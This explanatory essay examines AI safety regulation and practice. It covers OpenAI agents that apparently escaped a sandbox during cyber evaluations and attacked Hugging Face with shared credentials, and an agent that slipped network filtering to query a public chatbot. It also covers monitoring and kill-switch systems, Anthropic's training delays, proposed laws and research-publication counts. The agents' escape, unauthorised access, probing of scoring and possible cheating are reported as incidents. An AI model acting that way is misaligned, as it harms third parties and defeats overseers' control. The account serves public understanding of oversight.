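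AI would also be harder to regulate this way than drugs are. A drug's formula normally stays the same after approval, but OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and a regulator would have to decide which updates needed new trials. Doctors prescribe most drugs for known conditions, but people use chatbots for almost anything, so it is hard to decide who should be in a trial. A drug's side effects fall mainly on the people who take it, while a pathogen made with a model's help could infect people who had never used the model. Monitoring a model after release is a poor substitute for testing it beforehand when the danger is of this kind.

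The independence of drug approval would be easier to copy. A drug company can't approve its own medicine, but when testers' doubts about an update to GPT-4o conflicted with the measurements, the company that had built the update decided which to believe.

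## What safety work is needed during training and internal use?

AI companies long treated release as the main safety checkpoint, as regulators do with medicines, because an untested medicine does no harm to the public while it stays in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risks of a model that reached a "High" capability threshold before the company deployed it. Only a model that reached the next level, "Critical", also needed such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it.

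Testing just before release was early enough for chatbots, because a stranger who wanted help with a pathogen couldn't get it from a model that only the developer's staff could use. Stricter rules during training would have slowed research and added little protection, except against thieves who copied the weights.

It made less sense once companies trained models to use tools and work alone for hours. An agent that can run code on company computers may be able to reach other people's computers from there, long before its developer releases it.

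### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the company used versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model with their guardrails removed. Testers remove guardrails because refusals can hide the ability they want to measure. OpenAI meant to keep the agents in a sandbox, cut off from the internet and from one another.

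The agents got out. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to Sözcü's *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi*, which summarises OpenAI's report, one agent found 14 credentials for parts of Hugging Face's systems and shared them with the others. The agents then ran code on Hugging Face's servers and reached private data and credentials for further systems.

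METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked, which nobody had asked them to do. They thought the agents were less interested in the test answers, although Hugging Face stored these and cheating is the obvious explanation for what the agents did, also without being asked.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't establish until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

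No check before release could have prevented this, because the agents attacked during one. The filters on OpenAI's public products didn't help either, since the agents weren't using those products. Capability thresholds have a similar weakness if they trigger safeguards only after a test shows that a model has crossed them, because the test may be the model's first opportunity to do damage. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the incident was like a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and landing on people who weren't passengers.

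Better safety work during testing might well have prevented the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an improved monitoring system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the replay itself and already knew what it was looking for, but 30 hours would have given the security team plenty of time to respond.

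DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* carries a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives months earlier, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees are anonymous, but the Times saw the messages. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes all such concerns seriously. If the account is right, treating release as the main gate left testing unprotected and also made the release date a reason to hurry it.

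A model could also do harm without escaping. Companies now use their models to write much of the code for the next ones, and Transformer points out that a model doing this work could quietly falsify numbers or hide inconvenient results. If a developer tested such a model only before selling it, the developer might already have used it to build and check its successor.

### What OpenAI changed in August

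OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment. It used the time to harden its research systems and extend monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that many jobs involving GPT-6 Astra or cybersecurity also stopped until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and would build in safeguards earlier in development.

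OpenAI set no end date for the stopped jobs. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their training runs to meet the requirements. Researchers whose projects are on hold have a reason to do the safety work quickly, but also to argue that it is finished.

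By September OpenAI's practices for reinforcement learning had three parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring.

Alignment training is meant to prevent a model from having goals that lead it to break rules, or at least from acting as if it had them. Reinforcement learning can easily train a model to break rules instead, as in reward hacking, so OpenAI penalises agents that get around restrictions or go beyond what a user could reasonably expect.

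Containment limits the damage if that fails. OpenAI runs agents in sandboxes with fewer privileges and isolates more of its jobs from other systems.

Monitoring is meant to catch what the other two miss. Simple probes check for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, as in Anthropic's classifiers. Other models then examine the agent's reasoning and tool use. If they find something, an investigating agent can read the whole record and decide whether to alert a person. OpenAI monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations this way, along with its staff's use of its coding agent, Codex.

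In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring would require about 20% more computing. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that this is 20% of the "inference" being monitored, meaning the computing that a model uses to produce its output, rather than 20% of all OpenAI's computing. The percentage varies a lot between jobs. If a training run uses 1,000 chips to generate the agents' actions and 500 to update the weights, monitoring would need about 200 more chips, or 13% of the run's total.

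That is a lot of computing power for a company short of chips, but the amount needed may fall, as it did for Anthropic's classifiers. But monitoring agents is harder than checking a chatbot's answers, because each step in a long series of actions may look harmless.

### Eighteen questions to a chatbot

An incident with an agent in training tested all three parts on 20 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent was trying to identify the author of a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network filtering that let it send messages to a public chatbot. It asked the chatbot a question about the capital of France, got the right answer, and sent 18 more questions.

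Alignment training hadn't prevented this, although OpenAI said that the reward signal already correctly penalised such behaviour. The containment also had a flaw. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically, as OpenAI had expected it to, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

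Nobody seems to have been harmed, but OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. The company therefore abandoned that model and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

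In November OpenAI introduced a faster way to stop a run. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job now has an identity number, which the software running the model must check with a central service called Control Room before producing more output. Once a monitor or a person orders a stop, the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses every request. OpenAI put the control in the software that runs the model because researchers constantly rewrite the code for individual jobs and could easily leave out a safety feature.

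The two and a half hours in September and the 35 seconds aren't directly comparable, because the 35 seconds start only once someone has decided to stop the job. Part of the September delay came from not knowing whether to stop it. Control Room doesn't solve that problem, so OpenAI also needs staff who know they may halt an expensive run before they are sure anything is wrong.

### A review before each stage

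Later that month, OpenAI explained how these measures fit together. It divides its work on a model into three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. It uses the same kinds of protection at every stage, but in different proportions.

During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model's alignment, so it relies mostly on containment and monitoring. Each frontier model now trains in a sandbox inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one), on a network cut off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach.

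The risk rises when a model is deployed internally, because staff can connect it to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. Cutting off this access would defeat the purpose of deploying it, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, limits built into the surrounding system and real-time monitoring. It watches especially for agents that bypass security or send confidential data where they shouldn't.

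The move from training to internal use looks like the weakest point. An agent trained entirely offline first gets access to the live internet when staff start using it. Its good behaviour in the sandbox is limited evidence of what it will do with a real network, passwords and colleagues' messages. A developer could reduce this risk by giving staff access to the agent in stages, as OpenAI did for the public with GPT-2.

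Monitoring also depends on how much a model reveals about what it is doing. A model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to catch than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI calls this property "monitorability" and measures it during training and before deployment. If monitorability declines as models improve, the same monitoring system will catch less misbehavior each year.

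OpenAI says the new requirements have slowed its releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn, so the requirements evidently have some effect. But the reviewers are part of the company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review a decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

### Anthropic waits before pretraining

Anthropic moved some of its safety work to an even earlier stage. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

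The company wanted the time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Both are good reasons to wait before pretraining in particular, because the weights can be stolen once a run begins, and changes to the pretraining data have to be made before the model is trained on it.

Mathur describes safety work at Anthropic in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and begun replacing outside software with its own. It was also improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments.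 Before adopting a major new training method, it now assesses whether the method makes models less safe or harder to monitor.

Under a separate rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment and says the wait may get longer.

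He fears "recursive self-improvement", in which each AI model builds a more capable one with no human involved. He thinks current models can't do this but may be able to soon. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares a waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The waiting period would give people time to study each model before it could influence the next.

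Two weeks is a very short time to study a frontier model. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, and Lifland's group expected even that to cause only a modest delay.

The six-week delay is easier to defend, but it also looks smaller given how fast the work is moving. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). At that speed, Anthropic could lose six weeks of a year entirely and still make 1.77 times as much progress as the year before. It would lose less than that, because work on existing models continues. Amodei calls the delay very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that is small compared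 with a year's progress could still affect Anthropic's position among them.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei doesn't think companies will do enough voluntarily, and proposes that American legislation include five elements:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess a frontier model's alignment, security and monitoring before they began training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
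- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as sales.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Companies would have to admit these outside assessors, which Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do voluntarily.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A significantly more capable model could not contribute to research on future models for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
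- **Pacing the frontier.** Developers could not train or deploy models beyond set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first, second and fifth would give the state a say over models that nobody outside the company can use. Under similar rules, a drug company would need permission to make a new compound as well as to sell it. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses already work under roughly similar rules, and they are probably a better comparison than drug companies after July 2026.

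Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing development altogether. He argues that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but complains that Amodei asserts this last point without arguing for it. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every country joined. That is a fair question, because the argument about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that they ignore.

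### Altman and Brockman's limits

OpenAI's chief executive and its president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose that developers agree on limits to how capable "superintelligence" (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model does.

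They suggest measuring capability partly by "perplexity", a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model gives the words that actually come next a geometric mean probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Companies can calculate perplexity cheaply, and it doesn't depend on whether a model refuses to answer.

But perplexity mostly reflects pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at operating a computer without making it better at predicting text, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous because of what they could do with computers. Altman and Brockman would also use other evaluations, and the limits will have to rely heavily on those. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or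 what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Google, Meta and xAI

DT Next reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic, like OpenAI, have disclosed that their models escaped from test environments and attacked other computers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, blames very bad security and sloppy training at OpenAI in particular, but says other companies aren't much better.

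Less is public about what the others have changed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the companies' written policies as of 2025, lists commitments to test models during training as well as before and after deployment, and to halt development if dangerous abilities appeared before the safeguards were ready. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Meta's framework from earlier that year provided for stopping development if a model posed a critical risk that the company couldn't reduce. These policies predate the escapes, so they are weak evidence of current practice.

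Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. This pace means that a competitor that pauses can't expect Google to wait, though it doesn't prove that Google's internal checks are poor.

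### Where the law begins

Existing laws still attach most of their duties to release, with some important exceptions.

The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models that a company places on the European market, and exempts research and development before that point. Some duties can begin sooner. Once a developer knows that a general-purpose model will pass the Act's threshold for training computation, it has to notify the European Commission, and this may happen well before the model is finished. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life. A model that a company uses only for its own research, and never in a product, is probably exempt from most of the Act.

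California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers internal use more clearly. Developers must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it. The largest developers must also explain in a public safety framework how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and regularly send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, so large developers there should face similar duties from January 2027.

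None of the three makes a developer get permission before starting a training run. They mostly require companies to write down what they do and to report when something goes wrong. OpenAI explains how it meets the Californian and European rules in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and says there that some of its internal practices go further than the law requires.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI in November, calling the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). He blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The court has yet to rule on these allegations.

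### Is it enough to slow release?

The Observer article's proposal to control only release is attractive because it lets research continue, including research on safety, and lets regulators concentrate on the models that millions of people will use.

It works for harm that requires customers, such as fraud by strangers, but OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face without any release at all.

Containment takes time, which weakens the better version of the objection, that companies should contain models properly and otherwise carry on at full speed. This is roughly LeCun's view of the recent incidents. OpenAI had already tightened its containment when the agent found the gap in September, and the company needed a pause to close that gap and look for others. A company that adds new computers, tools and models every week also keeps adding ways for containment to fail.

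The objection is more persuasive about pretraining. At that stage a model predicts text and doesn't carry out tasks, so it is unlikely to break into anything. Delaying pretraining protects against theft and leaves time to improve the data, but it wouldn't have stopped the July attack. Slowing reinforcement learning and evaluation, where agents use tools, makes more sense for preventing attacks like that.

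### Do the rules protect the leaders?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, says Amodei's rules would let companies with large legal teams "close the club behind them". He also complains, in remarks reported by Freedom Bunker, that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it used fear to get rules that suited it.

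Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that he thought, based on long experience of corporate claims, that Anthropic's leaders meant what they said. Even if they did, a sincere person can still write a rule that happens to hurt competitors. According to Inc. Russia, Altman said on a podcast that the hard part of slowing down was finding a mechanism that didn't look like collusion or let the biggest developers close the market. He added that some people might be using real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for concentrating control in a few companies.

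Whether a rule favours large firms depends on how its cost grows with the size of the company. Monitoring that adds 20% to the cost of inference is less expensive for a small developer than a large one, because the small developer runs fewer agents. A waiting period applies only to companies that advance the frontier, so it mainly slows the leaders and lets others catch up. But secure computing clusters and a hundred extra safety staff cost about the same whether a company has ten million customers or a billion, and a new entrant at the frontier might not be able to afford them. Lawmakers could exempt smaller models, as the existing laws largely do, or pay for shared secure facilities. They can't exempt a small company that trains a dangerous model, since a break-in does the same damage whatever the company's size.

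Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer. An agency that can halt a training run could use that power to punish a company the government dislikes. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, but a developer that waits a year for an appeal may still lose its place in the market.

### A pause that nobody can see

The most damaging criticism of the voluntary measures is that outsiders can't check them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start. Anthropic decides when the safety work is good enough. It also decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day wait. Improving a model's ability to find security flaws, for instance, could count as safety work or as research that has to wait.

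The same author notes that Anthropic kept selling its models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But it held back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better.

There is some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already told investors about it in October, listing it as a business risk in the documents for its stock market listing, where a false statement can bring legal penalties. This is stronger evidence than a blog post that the company moved a date, but it gives little information about what the company did with the time.

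Amodei accepts the general point, writing in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". Altman and Brockman complain that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A company that pauses can't tell whether its rivals are using the time to catch up on safety or to get ahead.

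A law would replace some of this trust, but Mowshowitz doubts that mandatory reports and tests would be enough. He thinks xAI or Meta could meet the wording of a reporting rule without assessing much, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could do the same if they chose. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework written for California's law and another for its own use. His objection applies most to rules that require a document. A rule that sets a date is easier to enforce, because an inspector with access to the computing logs can see whether a new model worked on its successor in the first 60 days. The inspector would still need to know which jobs were exempt, and someone other than the developer would have to define that.

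## How do company and university researchers differ?

University researchers could help decide which of a developer's projects count as safety work, since they don't work for the developer. But they may define safety work differently from company researchers. Counts of published papers partly support the common view that companies study whatever makes models easier to sell while universities study harm to the public, though the gap is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

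### What each side publishes

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington).

Companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety, compared with 12% at the universities. Their safety research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing before deployment, and they have largely left ethics and bias to academics. Company papers received an average of 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers, so the companies' choices probably influence what other researchers study.

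The researchers then searched for topics where models already in use could do serious harm, such as medicine, finance and misinformation. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers on generative AI, whether or not they concerned safety, covered any of these topics. If companies had covered them at the same rate as universities, they would have published about 93 papers on them instead of 67.

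The table breaks this down by topic. A paper by several institutions counts as a fraction for each.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
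| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the gap comes from the first three topics. Companies wrote about invented facts and coding errors twice as often as universities did, perhaps because customers notice these faults. The two groups hardly differed on persuasion and flattery, and neither wrote much about them. None of the papers on persuasion and flattery dealt with addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots, which could matter a great deal to someone who talks to one every night.

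### How far to trust the count

To find the safety papers, the researchers first selected every paper whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "risk" or "evaluation", which left about half of the total. An OpenAI language model then reviewed these and rejected roughly two thirds. A language model also sorted the remaining papers into eight categories, again from titles and abstracts. Each paper could go into only one category, so a paper on flattery might be counted as alignment research and left out of the research on deployed products. The researchers ran the separate keyword search behind the table partly to get around this problem.

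The keywords are also imprecise. A paper counts as medical if it mentions hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so a study of chatbot users with depression might not qualify. Any paper with "financial" in its abstract counts as finance, although only 18% of the finance papers were about safety. Reward hacking counts as a deployment topic, but it usually begins in training. The researchers also left out system cards, where companies report many of their tests of a new model.

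The share also depends on the denominator. By a rough calculation from the researchers' tables, about 110 of the papers on these topics were also safety papers, which is around a sixth of all the safety research in the sample. That is much more than 4%, but it is still thin coverage for eight subjects this important.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked more closely at a narrower field, research on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 such papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it to the approach that fitted best.

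| Approach | Share of the 80 papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability (translating a model's internal calculations into concepts people can understand) | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 4% |
| Honesty | 4% |
| Safety by design | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 3% |
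| Studying models deliberately given a fault, such as deceptiveness | 1% |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0% |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0% |

The count of zero for interacting systems looks worse now that about 700 of OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face together. But Delaney and colleagues excluded some relevant Google DeepMind research on cooperation between agents because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords. They also corrected an early version of their paper after a coding error left out some studies. The count can't show whether companies neglect harm from products already in use, because it excluded work on deployed systems.

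There is no matching count for universities. The closest is *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), which reviewed 383 papers. It tested the idea that AI safety is mainly about human extinction, and found that most of the literature is about other subjects. The most common subject was noise and outliers, as when a program that recognises objects fails on a blurred photograph. The rarest was "undesirable behavior", which included papers on agents that tamper with their own rewards and theoretical papers on extinction.

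Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review shows how broad the peer-reviewed literature is, but it is a poor guide to how universities differ from companies, because company researchers also publish in peer-reviewed journals and conferences. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out most preprints (papers released before peer review), where a lot of safety research first appears. They also left out work specific to a single application, such as one hospital's diagnostic program, and ended their search on 1 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Many of the papers they found are about reliability, which Leveson would distinguish from safety.

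### What researchers say they want

Surveys can reveal priorities that don't appear in publications. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake.

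Of these researchers, 72% wanted more or much more research on AI safety, but they were divided on whether AI development should slow down. When asked what global pace would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. A researcher can therefore want both more safety research and faster progress.

In the survey's most quoted question, respondents estimated how likely it is that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The question also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, warns that expert guesses about something unprecedented may not be accurate.

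The wording of a question can change the answers by decades. Asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents gave a median date of 2042 for a 50% chance. Asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes a similar gap, of about 70 years, in the 2023 edition. Changes between editions also need careful interpretation. The first two, in 2016 and 2022, covered only researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

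False information worried the respondents most. It was a substantial or extreme concern for 83% of them, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with the wrong goals. Yet the five companies in the publication count produced the equivalent of eight papers on misinformation in just over five years.

Portfolio's figures combine company researchers with everyone else, so they don't show whether company researchers answered differently. The sample probably also contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts recruits from.

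Other surveys suggest that results depend on who answers and how. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. That is compatible with a median estimate of 10%, since people can take a risk seriously and still worry more about other things. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace. This looks like a shift towards caution after the Hugging Face attack, but the sample is small and the question was different.

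For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted a larger panel of 272 experts from companies, universities, government and civil society. The experts saw one another's reasoning between rounds, then each chose three top concerns from 24 kinds of risk. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Random choices would have put each risk on 12.5% of lists on average, so the experts agreed somewhat, but not much.

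### Possible reasons for the difference

Companies can see how people use their models, and outsiders mostly can't. This difference doesn't explain what each side studies, because it should lead companies to publish more than universities about medicine and misinformation, and they publish less. It does limit what academics can find out. For example, they can test whether a chatbot makes false medical claims, but they can't count the patients who believed those claims.

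Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders different levels of access. Academics with verified identities would get limited samples of usage records, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies that shared data and researchers who examined it would have some protection from lawsuits. That protection seems sensible, because companies currently have a good reason to keep usage records private if the records could be used against them in court.

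Few universities can afford the computing power for large pretraining experiments, so companies have a clear advantage in research on how to build models safely. Academics can still fine-tune open-weight models and study their inner workings. Delaney and colleagues think universities may be particularly well suited to interpretability, which doesn't require the largest models. But studying misinformation often needs little computing power, so cost can't explain why companies publish so little about it.

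Commercial incentives fit the evidence best. Delaney and colleagues asked how each approach would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Training on human feedback, the most common subject, makes a chatbot more helpful as well as safer. Companies have less reason to study models deliberately given a fault, because a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if it knew how its products might fail. The three companies had published one paper on such models.

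Interpretability fits this pattern less well, since it was the second most common subject even though most customers would never notice an advance in it. Anthropic wrote most of those papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may be the reason. Strauss and colleagues think that a belief in catastrophic risk has also led companies to focus on the model itself rather than its everyday uses. Paper counts can't establish companies' motives, because a company that fears extinction and one that wants a more popular chatbot may both publish research on alignment.

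Incentives can also change quickly. In 2024, none of the 80 papers was about controlling a model that might be misaligned. Two years later, OpenAI was monitoring all its frontier training runs for this purpose, after an attack damaged its reputation and caused it legal trouble.

Companies may do safety research that they never publish. A paper on defending against jailbreaks could help attackers, and a method that makes models both safer and more capable could help competitors. Strauss and colleagues found that published research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. But Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably less, so company secrecy probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

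The evidence is weakest on training and funding. Academics often move to company laboratories and back, which should limit any difference in training, although the two groups write few papers together. Funding probably matters more for approaches that companies have little reason to pursue. Delaney and colleagues expected three such approaches to progress slowly without outside money: safety by design, the study of deliberately faulty models, and research on risks from interacting systems. Britain's £59 million programme on guaranteed safety shows that a government can fund one of these, but neither publication study tested whether grants change what researchers work on.

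### Neither side speaks with one voice

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years before resigning in September 2026. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

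Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, publicly echoed the warning and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% (Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026)). He and Coxon seem to agree about the danger but disagree about whether to stay.

Later that month the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports some of their reasons for staying or leaving. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI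 company pays her.

Several of those interviewed said that their companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, also rejected the idea that companies can slow down only if their competitors do. "If you’re doing a very dangerous thing, you should just slow down," he said in The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*. He differs on this from Amodei, whose plan relies heavily on coordination.

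These accounts are useful evidence about what it is like to work at the companies, but they don't show how common such views are. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and a large share of them came from safety teams. This kind of selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts extinction question from people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Their median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023.

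Former employees' silence is also hard to interpret. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Someone who left without complaint may have had no concerns, or may have stayed quiet to keep their shares.

University researchers have less to lose by speaking out than company researchers, and they disagree at least as much. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knew enough to give a number.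 Working at a university is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a researcher thinks AI is.

### A safety team, or safety in every team

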